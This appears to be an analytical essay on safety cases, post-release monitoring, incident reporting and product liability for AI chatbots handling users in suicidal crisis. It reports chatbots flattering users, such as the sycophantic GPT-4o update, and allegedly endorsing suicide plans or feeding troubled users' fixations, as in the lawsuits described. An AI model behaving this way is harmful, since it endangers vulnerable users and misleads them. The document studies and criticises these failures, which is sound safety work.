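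The grading should also suit the claim. *When Patients Cut In* (2026), a study of a clinical chatbot, gives its grading model a list of hazardous scenarios and fails a conversation if any of them occurs. It also tells the grader that missing a hazard is more dangerous than raising a false alarm. A developer trying to disprove its own claim should accept that clinicians will then have more false alarms to read.

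Some European chatbots collect health questionnaires from patients, including questions about self-harm. *Reaching the last mile?* (2026) compares four ways to handle those questions: leaving them out, pointing patients to crisis resources, alerting clinicians automatically, and acting as a crisis service. The choice strongly affects whether the chatbot counts as a medical device. A company could be tempted to pick a weaker safeguard to avoid regulation, so it should explain in its safety case why it rejected the stronger ones. Leaving out the questions may be negligent for patients with a raised suicide risk, such as stroke survivors.

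A general-purpose assistant has no clinician to alert, so its developer would need an arrangement with a crisis service. Saltz and Leibowicz report a suggestion that chatbots could act like the "gatekeepers" in some suicide-prevention training, ordinary people who learn to ask about suicide, persuade someone to accept help, and refer them. This role would be modest, and all three parts of it could be tested. Evidence that escalation works would have to come from the crisis service as well as the chatbot, because a referral fails if nobody answers the line.

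Correction is the hardest sub-claim to support before release, because the developer can show only its plans and its record with earlier models. Waymo's school-bus recall shows that a correction can fail, since the company's cars continued to pass school buses illegally after an update.

### When two safeguards miss the same people

Two safeguards that each miss one crisis in 100 will together miss only one in 10,000 if their misses are independent, which the experiment with aircraft software gives reason to doubt. A small group of people whom both layers find hard to understand is enough to ruin that figure. Say that 2% of people in crisis express their distress so indirectly that each layer misses 40% of them, while each layer misses only 0.2% of everyone else. Each layer's overall miss rate is then

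0.02 × 0.4 + 0.98 × 0.002 ≈ 0.01,

the same one in 100 as before. But even if the layers fail independently within each group, the share of crises that both miss is

0.02 × 0.4² + 0.98 × 0.002² ≈ 0.0032,

or about one in 310. That is 32 times the rate for independent misses, and nearly all the people missed by both belong to the 2%. A third layer of the same kind would bring the rate to about one in 780, when multiplying the averages would promise one in a million.

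Other common causes are easier to find by looking at how the product works. Two models may have learned from the same labelled examples. If the crisis-line panel appears only when the classifier raises a flag, it won't appear in a conversation the classifier misses. Human reviewers who see only flagged conversations won't see that conversation either. One faulty update could also weaken several layers at once.

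The direct test is to collect crises that the first layer mishandled and count how many the second one catches. The audit of Ash did something close to this when it checked how the chatbot responded in conversations that the safety classifier had missed. Proving near-independence this way requires many crises. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 300 first-layer failures, with no misses by the second layer, to show that the second misses at most one in 100 of them. If the first layer fails once in 100 crises, finding those 300 failures takes about 30,000 crises.

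Showing that the layers fail together takes a much smaller test. In the example above, the second layer misses about a third of the first layer's failures, so a sample of 30 first-layer failures would probably contain about ten that got past both. A developer that can't run the full test can still run this one before multiplying the layers' failure rates.

### How far AI safety cases have come

Interest in safety cases for AI has grown quickly since 2024. Feakins and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks, and that the UK's AI Security Institute has made them a research topic. Most of this work concerns large-scale catastrophe. One influential definition of catastrophic harm begins at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, so a developer could follow it carefully and never consider a user's suicide. Feakins and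 colleagues note that such definitions leave out psychological harm from sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

Feakins and colleagues mainly criticize the timing of AI safety cases. Many developers wait until a model is finished, then argue that it is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. The paper contrasts this with aircraft engines, whose safety rests on decisions that engineers made throughout development, with tests as one step among many. For an assistant, those decisions would include whether training rewards agreement and whether the product encourages very long conversations, and a test score can't show that anyone considered the alternatives.

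*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers reusable templates and explains why traditional safety cases suit AI poorly. Developers discover what a model can do after training it, instead of specifying it beforehand. There is often no agreed right answer to test against, as when clinicians disagree. A supplier may also change a model without telling the companies that build on it, leaving their safety cases out of date. Lee and colleagues propose linking claims to live measurements and having an outside body validate each version. They try out their approach on a government system for evaluating tenders, which is a very different use of AI from a chatbot conversation about suicide.

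*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) shows where evidence about AI could go in a DCB0129 hazard log and safety case. For large language models, it suggests using model cards and descriptions of the training data and architecture. These documents can help identify hazards, but they are poor evidence that a control works, because a model card can describe a safeguard that fails.

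Templates, hazard logs, rubrics and audits for an assistant's safety case exist, but no large developer appears to have published a complete safety case for users in suicidal crisis. System cards come closest. They contain plenty of evidence but usually don't state a top-level claim or list what would defeat it.

### The danger of a paper exercise

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led *The Nimrod Review* (2009), later said that the original manufacturers took four years to write it. The engineers and crews who worked on the plane had no part in it, and few knew that it existed. By his account, officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session with 40% of the risks still open or badly controlled, including the fire risk that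 destroyed the aircraft.

In the executive summary of his review, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A developer whose assistant has handled billions of conversations could easily make the same assumption. Haddon-Cave also found that military safety cases gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. An unweighted error rate has the same fault because it counts trivial and catastrophic errors equally.

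He nevertheless considers safety cases "invaluable", and wanted the military to write shorter ones itself with help from the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. For a chatbot, the equivalent people would include crisis counsellors, the staff who read users' reports, and people who have talked to a chatbot while suicidal. He also proposed calling the documents "risk cases" so that writers wouldn't assume the system was safe, but Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence has since rejected risk cases as a method.

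Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, doubts that better management would be enough. She set out her objections in a 2011 paper, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, and summarised them on an engineers' mailing list (Leveson, 2014). In the summary, she argued that people trying to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and that reviewers have the same confirmation bias. She also doubted that regulators could find enough experts to judge every kind of argument. Britain had about as many offshore inspectors as rigs, while the United States had roughly 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations.

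Habli and colleagues, who defend safety cases, call the risk of confirmation bias credible, but say that some objections rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only ever write the case at the end. Feakins and colleagues, however, say that AI developers often do write it only at the end. According to research cited by Hobbs (2015) in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, a case free of the bias is extremely difficult to produce and may be impossible.

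Wilkinson's answer is to have a well-qualified regulator challenge the case rigorously. This suits North Sea oil, but it requires a regulator with the power to reject the case, and most general-purpose assistants have no such regulator. Leveson's point about numbers is less of a problem for chatbots, since a few companies make the most popular ones and a small team could review them all. Her point about expertise is more serious, because that team would need clinicians, statisticians and language model experts, many of whom the same companies would like to hire.

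Until such a regulator exists, a developer could pay outside clinicians and testers to try to refute the safety case, let them choose their own methods, and publish their findings with its reply. It should also write down, before testing, which results would make it abandon each sub-claim. These steps would not remove the bias, but they would make a bad result harder to explain away.

The developer should also say how confident it is. If it is 95% confident in each of five sub-claims and the top claim needs all five, its confidence in the top claim could be as low as 75%. This calculation is a good check on overconfidence, but its inputs are only judgments. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any proposed method of calculating confidence gives trustworthy results in practice. A reviewer would get more help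 from a plain statement that escalation is the weakest sub-claim, because nobody has followed up with the users, than from a figure of 75%.

Nobody has shown that safety cases prevent accidents better than fixed rules do. Leveson notes that civil aviation, which has one of the best safety records, relies on fixed rules. Wilkinson accepts that there are few rigorous studies, but cites a 2003 review which found that safety cases helped companies identify hazards, sometimes because nobody had examined their operations so systematically before. Major accidents are too rare to settle the question with a simple comparison. But aviation's rules draw on lessons from decades of crashes, and chatbot developers have no comparable rulebook. A safety case is therefore the better choice for them for now, and they could base their first fixed rules on the failures it uncovers.

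## Monitoring the released assistant and responding to single events

A safety case relies on the developer finding and repairing grave failures after release, and an average error rate is a poor way to find them. Suppose an assistant gives about 100,000 unacceptable answers a week, and an update adds ten that could each contribute to a death. The total rises by 0.01%, but a count that size typically varies by about 300 by chance, so the rate would look stable. If graders read a random 1% of all answers, they would have about a 10% chance of seeing any of the ten.

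Investigating one death can reveal much more, because every user of a model is exposed to the same fault. Medicine has long investigated single deaths in this way.

### How medicine handles single deaths

US medical device makers must report individual events, however rare. Under 21 CFR Part 803, a manufacturer has 30 calendar days to tell the FDA about information that reasonably suggests its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The deadline is five work days if the public needs protection from an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. Hospitals must report a device-related death to the FDA and the manufacturer within ten work days. The EU generally allows 15 days for a serious incident, but only ten for a death and two for a serious threat to public health.

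A medical device manufacturer doesn't have to prove the cause before it reports, and a report is not an admission of fault. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. This duty would suit chatbots especially well, since developers can read a dangerous answer but seldom learn what the user did next. Most general-purpose assistants aren't legally medical devices, so these duties don't apply to them.

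When a company recalls a device, the FDA puts the recall in one of three classes:

| Class | Danger from using the product |
|---|---|
| I | a reasonable probability of death or serious harm to health |
| II | temporary or reversible harm, or a remote probability of serious harm |
| III | harm to health is unlikely |

A recall can mean repairing a product where it is instead of removing it, so a software update for an assistant could count as a recall.

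Hospitals investigate unexpected deaths too. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, expects a thorough analysis within 45 business days of certain deaths, including some suicides soon after discharge. Some evidence suggests that such reviews help. In 2012, While and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that suicide rates among mental health patients in England and Wales fell by about a tenth after services adopted multidisciplinary reviews of suicides. Services made other improvements in the same years, so the reviews may not have caused the fall.

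Individual reports are good for discovering a fault, but a developer still needs a rate to find out how widespread it is. The FDA warns that its public database of device reports can't show how often a device fails, because many events go unreported and nobody knows how many people used the device safely.

### Why most alarms are false

A company can't read every conversation, so it needs an automated detector. Suppose a million conversations include 100 in which the assistant fails badly. A detector that catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations will raise 90 real alarms and 9,999 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real, and the detector misses ten failures.

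In general, if *p* is the share of conversations with a failure, *s* the share of failures that the detector catches and *f* the share of other conversations that it wrongly flags, the share of alarms that are real is

*sp* ÷ (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When *p* is tiny, this share depends mostly on *f*. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one safe conversation in 11,000. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more failures, as in these invented settings:

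| Failures caught | Safe conversations wrongly flagged | Real alarms | False alarms | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 10 |
| 60% | 0.05% | 60 | 500 | 40 |
| 30% | 0.001% | 30 | 10 | 70 |

OpenAI acknowledged the trade-off in a footnote to its October 2025 figures. It defined precision as the fraction of flagged conversations that are unsafe, and recall as the fraction of unsafe conversations that the system detects. It wrote, "To get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives".

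Human review helps, but it takes a lot of labor. At five minutes each, the 10,089 alarms in the first row would take about 840 hours to read. A service with a billion messages a day, in conversations of ten messages, would need roughly 10,500 full-time reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they confirm 90% of real alarms and 5% of false ones, they will forward 81 real cases and 500 false ones.

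Users in danger are somewhat easier to detect than dangerous answers because they are more common. But if 0.15% of users are at risk, only about 12% of the users flagged by the same detector would be at risk.

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what an alarm leads to. A helpline banner shown by mistake does a user very little harm, but a mistaken call to a relative can expose a secret, and a mistaken police visit can be dangerous. A developer should therefore set a low threshold for showing the banner and require much stronger evidence before calling the police.

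Review also reduces users' privacy. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked documents to describe people reading ChatGPT users' prompts, some of them sensitive and personal, to improve OpenAI's models. That work has a different purpose from safety review, but users may not distinguish them. Someone like Sophie Rottenberg, who according to NPR told only a chatbot about her suicidal thoughts, might tell nobody if she expected strangers to read the conversation.

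### What companies do now

In May 2026, OpenAI introduced *safety summaries*, short notes that carry warning signs from one chat to the next. A separate model writes them, and OpenAI says it keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, the update improved safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

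If those gains are relative, at most 72% of the self-harm responses and 66% of the harm-to-others responses in these hard-case tests were safe before. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower score matters because a false note, such as one that mistakes a novelist's plot for a plan, could affect several later chats. OpenAI found no meaningful difference in users' preferences in everyday conversations, which is reassuring about the average user but is weak evidence about the few who get a false note.

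OpenAI also moves some sensitive conversations to safer models. This can reduce harm without cutting users off, provided the detector flags the danger.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult user nominate another adult as a contact, who has a week to accept. If the system detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may alert the contact and offers ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case and aim to finish in under an hour. Any alert gives only the general reason, without a transcript. OpenAI admits that an alert may not reflect exactly what the user is experiencing.

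Users choose the contact in advance, so the feature intrudes less than an unexpected police visit. But it doesn't help people who have nobody to nominate or don't want anyone to know. If 5% of people at risk signed up, even perfect detection would leave the other 95% without this protection.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes its review process for potential violence. Automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff read it in context. They can dismiss the case, send it for deeper investigation against structured criteria, or ban the user. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others, even if the user hasn't named a target, a method and a time. Users can appeal against bans. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

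OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). The company didn't say how many led to charges or how the total compared with earlier quarters. The number could reflect good detection, excessive caution or a rise in threats. In one case that OpenAI cited, Brazilian authorities held a man for 54 days over an alleged plan to kill his son and attack police officers. He denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. Judging an assistant's part in a conversation requires its replies as well as the user's messages.

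Missing a real threat can be far worse than a false alarm. Families of victims of a school shooting in British Columbia have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT was complicit (NBC Palm Springs, *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections*, 2026). OpenAI has since announced that ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which someone fixates on violence. If that happens repeatedly, OpenAI may pause the account (Constantin, *ChatGPT teen safety*, 2026).

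Independent testers have found a gap in OpenAI's alerts for parents. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026), they explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, but no alert arrived. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, so the institute suspects that they depend more on accumulated history than on severity. Waiting for a history would reduce false alarms, but it would miss a teenager who opens an account during a crisis. With only about a dozen accounts tested, the true chance of an alert on a new account could still be as high as 22%, even if those accounts were typical. The institute takes some funding from companies whose products it evaluates, though it says it keeps full editorial independence.

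Other developers rely more on the user to act. Anthropic runs a classifier on conversations in its own app and shows a banner with crisis resources when it detects a risk of suicide or self-harm. Google's Gemini directs people in crisis to a hotline. Character.AI, whose users talk to fictional characters, stopped offering open-ended chats to people under 18 in November 2025. That limit doesn't depend on detecting a crisis, but it requires a reliable way to tell users' ages and excludes teenagers who came to no harm.

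### A response procedure

Detecting an event is useful only if someone has to act on it, so a developer could adopt the following triggers before release. The deadlines are illustrative, though the last two match those in the device rules.

| What the developer learns | What it does | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| a conversation may have contributed to a death or lasting severe injury | preserves the records and opens an investigation | one day |
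| someone reproduces a potentially fatal answer, with no known injury | repairs the fault or restricts the affected use | five work days |
| several serious failures share a pattern | has clinicians review similar conversations | 30 days |

The investigators should keep the transcript, the model version, its standing instructions, the detector's scores and any safety summaries. They can then replay the conversation up to the dangerous answer and sample, say, 1,000 new answers from each version of the model. If the current version fails 50 times and the previous version never fails, the update is the likely cause. If neither fails, the investigators should suspect something the replay left out, such as the assistant's memory of earlier chats. They should also search other users' conversations for the same fault.

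The people in charge of responding to an event shouldn't report to the team responsible for the product's growth, and they need the authority to restrict a model without that team's consent. If someone has died, at least one clinician from outside the company should take part in the response.

A developer should usually start with the narrowest restriction that contains the fault, such as switching off memory or sending affected conversations to another model. If it can't tell which conversations are affected, or the restriction fails a test, it should withdraw the version. Suppose an old model gives 200 dangerous answers a week and its replacement would give 20 in the same conversations. Routing 90% of those conversations to the replacement leaves about 38 dangerous answers (20 from the old model and 18 from the new one). Full withdrawal would prevent another 18, but the developer would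 have to weigh that against any harm withdrawal would do to people who depend on the old model.

After fixing and retesting the assistant, the developer should publicly report which version was affected, what type of failure occurred, how many similar conversations it found, what it changed and how the retests went. It should omit details of self-harm methods and seek the family's consent before describing a death.

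OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, with anonymised examples and data on violence and other safety issues. Rijo notes that the company has not committed to specific metrics. Six months is too long for other developers to wait for news of a potentially fatal fault, so urgent findings need to be reported faster.

David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, resigned in 2026 and criticised the company's habit of releasing products and improving the safeguards as problems appear. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He is right that monitoring finds some faults only after they have hurt someone.

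Releasing a model gradually can limit the damage. With 100 million conversations a day and one potentially fatal failure per million, a full release produces 100 such failures a day. A release to 1% of users produces about one a day, or seven in a week. The detector described earlier would catch about six of those seven, but reviewers would have to find them among 70,000 false alarms. Gradual release therefore limits the damage only if the company has enough reviewers and waits for their findings before releasing the model to more users.

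### How OpenAI handled GPT-4o

Such a procedure might have changed OpenAI's decisions about GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model until August 2025. In March 2025, OpenAI executives received emails from users about strange, revelatory conversations with ChatGPT, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. A study that month by OpenAI and an MIT lab had troubling findings about heavy users. Safety researchers suggested reminders to take a break, but some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and the company set the idea aside for months. Those doubts might have been a good reason not to draw firm conclusions about harm, but they were a weaker reason to delay a simple precaution. Under the procedure above, the emails would have led clinicians to review similar conversations regardless of the average error rate.

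The next month, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, then began withdrawing it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) reports that the company's tests had generally looked good and that users in a trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The episode shows that a developer can withdraw a version of a model quickly, and why a few experts' concerns should be enough to hold up a release until someone has investigated them.

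OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026) reports that OpenAI restored the model within 24 hours after requests from paying customers. Later that month, Adam Raine's parents filed their lawsuit, which alleges that he had been using GPT-4o.

Evidence against the older model, GPT-4o, grew while it remained available. In October, OpenAI reported that clinicians comparing answers in difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide had found 52% fewer undesired answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The test doesn't show that GPT-4o caused more deaths, and routing sensitive conversations to safer models may have protected many of its remaining users. But OpenAI didn't publish how often the routing failed to catch users in crisis, so outsiders can't tell whether it was an adequate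 substitute for withdrawing the model.

OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) wrote that newer models offered the warmth and creative help that users had valued, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It didn't give safety as a reason. With 800 million users, 0.1% would be up to 800,000 people, and those most attached to the model may have been especially vulnerable. Low use is a good commercial reason to retire a model, but it doesn't show how much danger the remaining users face.

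Withdrawing GPT-4o also had drawbacks. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes users so attached to the model that they began building their own versions. The model remained available to software developers through OpenAI's programming interface, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. People who switch to that interface to keep using the model may lose ChatGPT's routing and alerts.

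On this evidence, OpenAI had good reason to give attached users time to adjust, but not to restore the model without publishing a safety assessment. It could have limited GPT-4o to ordinary conversations, published the routing system's miss rate and set a retirement date in August. If the miss rate was high, OpenAI should have withdrawn the model sooner.

### Learning what happened to users

When someone stops writing to a chatbot, the developer can't tell whether they recovered, changed products or died. Even families may not know that a chatbot was involved. Laura Reiley has written that her family discovered her daughter Sophie Rottenberg's chatbot conversations five months after Sophie died.

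The public often learns about such cases through lawsuits, which are an unrepresentative sample because a family must find the transcript, suspect the chatbot and decide to sue. Courts may also keep the evidence private. OpenAI submitted the Raine transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database depend largely on news reports. There is no shared register to which all developers must report deaths and near misses.

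A better register would accept reports from developers, families, clinicians and coroners in one format. Each entry would record the product and version, the type of failure, its severity, what is known about the outcome and whether investigators could reproduce the chatbot's answer. Britain's National Confidential Inquiry into Suicide and Safety in Mental Health is a partial model. It collects details from clinicians about patients who died by suicide, and it could add questions about chatbot use.

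Reporting a death to the register should require more than recent chatbot use, such as a serious failure in the conversation or a plausible account of how the conversation contributed. Otherwise, coincidental deaths could overwhelm the register, since roughly 1,400 of ChatGPT's weekly users would be expected to die by suicide each week even if it had no effect. A dangerous answer should also be reportable without a known injury, as a device malfunction is.

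The cause of an event would often remain uncertain. Platformer raised the question of how far chatbots trigger or worsen users' conditions, and a single transcript is rarely enough to settle it. Drug safety reviewers face the same difficulty, and grade the link between a drug and an event as, for example, "probable", "possible" or "unlikely". Investigators could grade the link between a chatbot and an event in the same way, considering the timing, the person's earlier risk and whether they acted on what the assistant wrote.

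With enough cases, researchers could also compare people who died with similar users who survived. Suppose 40 of 200 users who died had received a serious failure in their last month, against 20 of 200 survivors with similar warning signs. The odds of having received a failure would be 2.25 times as high among those who died:

(40 ÷ 160) ÷ (20 ÷ 180) = 2.25.

That would be a strong reason to investigate, but it wouldn't prove that the failures caused deaths, because people in deeper crisis may send more messages and so receive more bad answers. As in a trial of safeguards, someone would have to link accounts to death records. An independent body could do this and give developers only the results, though some users would reasonably object even to that.

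Developers have their own reason to resist, because a company that searches hard for failures creates evidence that families can use against it and looks worse than a competitor that doesn't search. Aviation has partly solved this problem. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, receives confidential safety reports from pilots and others, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. A chatbot register could likewise keep early reports of near misses confidential. Keeping reports of deaths confidential would be harder to defend, because it could prevent a family from learning what the assistant had told their relative.

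## Checking the design against product liability law

The evidence a developer gathers about its assistant's failures may end up in court. In the United States, the toughest form of product liability, *strict liability*, can make a company pay for injuries from a defective product even if it took all reasonable care. A court has to decide whether the assistant is a product, what kind of defect it has, whether the defect caused the injury, and whether free speech or internet law blocks the claim. An average error rate is relevant to only some of these questions.

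### Product or service

Strict liability covers products but not services. Someone hurt by bad legal advice has to prove that the lawyer was careless, while someone hurt by an exploding bottle can recover damages even if the bottler was careful. So OpenAI has a good reason to call ChatGPT "a software-based service," as it does in its California court filings, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

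The description is plausible because users never receive a copy of the model, which generates each answer on request on OpenAI's computers. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) cites a California tax case in which the court looked for the "true object" of a sale and decided that software delivered on punched cards was a service. Google makes a related argument in a suit over a man's suicide, contending that a chatbot's dynamic outputs are not suitable targets for product liability, according to *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (Mealey's, 2026).

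Cases about books give OpenAI some support. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after they relied on a mushroom encyclopedia and ate poisonous mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. But it distinguished aeronautical charts, which pilots use as a tool, like a compass. It also suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed for might count as a product. A chatbot that gives fatal medical advice resembles both the encyclopedia and the chart.

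The best-known ruling on a chatbot came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. The company argued that its app was a service. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of a federal trial court in Florida, ruled that the app was a product only so far as the claims arose from defects in it, not from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included failing to check users' ages, giving users no way to report problems, and giving characters human mannerisms. In her view, the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged defects.

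The ruling gives the California families only limited support. Conway was deciding only whether the case could continue, so she had to assume that the allegations were true. She applied Florida law, and the parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning. California trial courts have ruled differently on whether apps are products. In 2023 one found Facebook more like a service than a product. McLaughlin (2023), in *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc*, allowed a claim about the Uber app to proceed because alleging that the app was a product was enough at that stage.

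The app can also be hard to separate from the ideas in it. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) describes Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon whose father blames ChatGPT for his death. By the father's count, the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. *Garcia* offers little support for a claim that a Greek idea about the good life harmed the boy, but a claim that OpenAI trained the model to keep feeding back whatever a troubled user was fixated on would concern the design.

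The second reading seems better for most failures of this kind. An author chooses the words of a book, but nobody at OpenAI chose the words Mathias read. The company chose the training, memory and safeguards, which made some answers likely and others rare. Those were design decisions in the ordinary sense, even though their result is text.

### The coordinated California cases

California can bring similar lawsuits before one judge so that several courts don't have to hear the same arguments. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) did this in February for 12 suits against OpenAI, including the one by Adam Raine's parents. The proceeding is called the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, or JCCP 5431. OpenAI supported coordination, and the Raines opposed it. The court paused all 12 cases until a coordinating judge took over.

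The plaintiffs who asked for coordination allege that ChatGPT is dangerous by design. They object to its memory of intimate details, its human-like displays of empathy, its flattery, its tendency to prolong conversations, and its round-the-clock availability, which can displace other people. These are features of the whole product, so the claims fit the approach in *Garcia*.

By July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers had told the judge to expect 50 or more, according to Swift (2026) in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. In October Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three more against OpenAI, including one over Mathias Habib's death. By 1 December 2026 the coordinated proceeding reportedly included 33 suits. No public ruling there appears to have settled whether ChatGPT is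 a product, and no trial date appears to be set. Swift expects the litigation to last for years.

Neither the name of the proceeding nor recent verdicts against social media companies decide the point. Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) reports that verdicts in California and New Mexico in March held such companies liable for harm to minors. Those verdicts show that juries will blame software for an injury, but a social network mostly distributes what other people write.

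### Which kind of defect

American law recognises three kinds of defect. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary by the American Law Institute, defines them roughly as follows:

| Defect | Definition | Example in a car |
|---|---|---|
| manufacturing | the item departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was | one car leaves the factory with a cracked brake line |
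| design | a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and leaving it out makes the product not reasonably safe | every car has its fuel tank where a rear collision can puncture it |
| warning | reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and leaving them out makes the product not reasonably safe | the manual doesn't mention that the car may tip over when heavily loaded |

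A low defect rate is no defence to a manufacturing defect claim. If one bottle in ten million explodes because of a flaw in the glass, the bottler is liable to the person it injures. Strict liability spreads the cost of such accidents over everyone who buys the product.

Families would therefore gain a lot if a dangerous answer counted as a manufacturing defect, and there is an argument that it should. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court described a product with a manufacturing defect as one that differs from "the manufacturer's intended result" or from other supposedly identical units. OpenAI publishes how it wants its models to behave, and an answer that endorses a suicide plan is not the intended result. The software also draws each answer at random, so one user may get a dangerous answer when the same message could get another user a good one.

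But every user of a version talks to the same model, and the random draw is part of how OpenAI designed it, so the bad answer comes from the product working as built. If any departure from the company's aims were a manufacturing defect, few cases would be left in the design defect category, because no maker intends its product to injure people. The families' lawyers seem to agree. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges defective design and failure to warn, under both strict liability and negligence, but no manufacturing defect.

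### Two tests for a defective design

*Barker* also set out California's tests for design defects. Ray Barker was hurt while operating a high-lift loader on uneven ground, and argued that the loader should have had stabilising arms and better protection for the driver. The court held that he could win in either of two ways.

Under the *consumer-expectation test*, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect when using it in an intended or foreseeable way. Under the *risk-utility test*, once the injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury may consider how serious and how likely the danger is, whether a safer design was feasible, and what the safer design's cost and disadvantages would have been.

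An average error rate has little bearing on the first test, which is based on consumer expectations. An ordinary parent expects a homework assistant not to help a child plan suicide, and would still expect this after reading that 99.9% of its answers are acceptable. A developer could reply that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes. That knowledge may lower people's expectations about dates and sums, but it's doubtful that many users expect the mistakes to include encouraging suicide.

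OpenAI's better reply is that the consumer-expectation test doesn't apply. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), a driver's ankles were crushed when a wheel collapsed into the floor of her car. The California Supreme Court held that the test applies only when everyday experience tells jurors how safe a product should be, and that it doesn't tell them how a car frame should behave in a particular collision. Jurors may also need experts to judge how a language model should respond to an ambiguous remark late in a long chat. An explicit endorsement of a suicide plan seems much easier for them to judge.

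### How a failure rate enters the risk-utility test

The likelihood of harm is one of the factors in the risk-utility test, so a failure rate is relevant here. Suppose an assistant has a million conversations a year with people in crisis, among a much larger number of ordinary ones. One in 100 of its potentially fatal answers leads to a death. A safer design would prevent 80% of these deaths at a cost of $20 million a year. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, the comparison could come out like this:

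| | Assistant G | Assistant H | Assistant I |
|---|---|---|---|
| all conversations | 1 billion | 10 billion | 1 billion |
| potentially fatal answers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| failure rate over all conversations | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
| failure rate among people in crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| deaths the safer design prevents | 8 | 8 | 0.8 |
| value of preventing them | $80 million | $80 million | $8 million |
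| cost of the safer design | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| whom the comparison favours | injured user | injured user | developer |

H and I have the same overall failure rate, but only I is safer than G, and its developer should be able to use that in its defence. H looks safer than G only because it has nine billion more harmless conversations, which save nobody. The number of ordinary conversations would matter if the safeguard had to read all of them, because it would then cost more to run.

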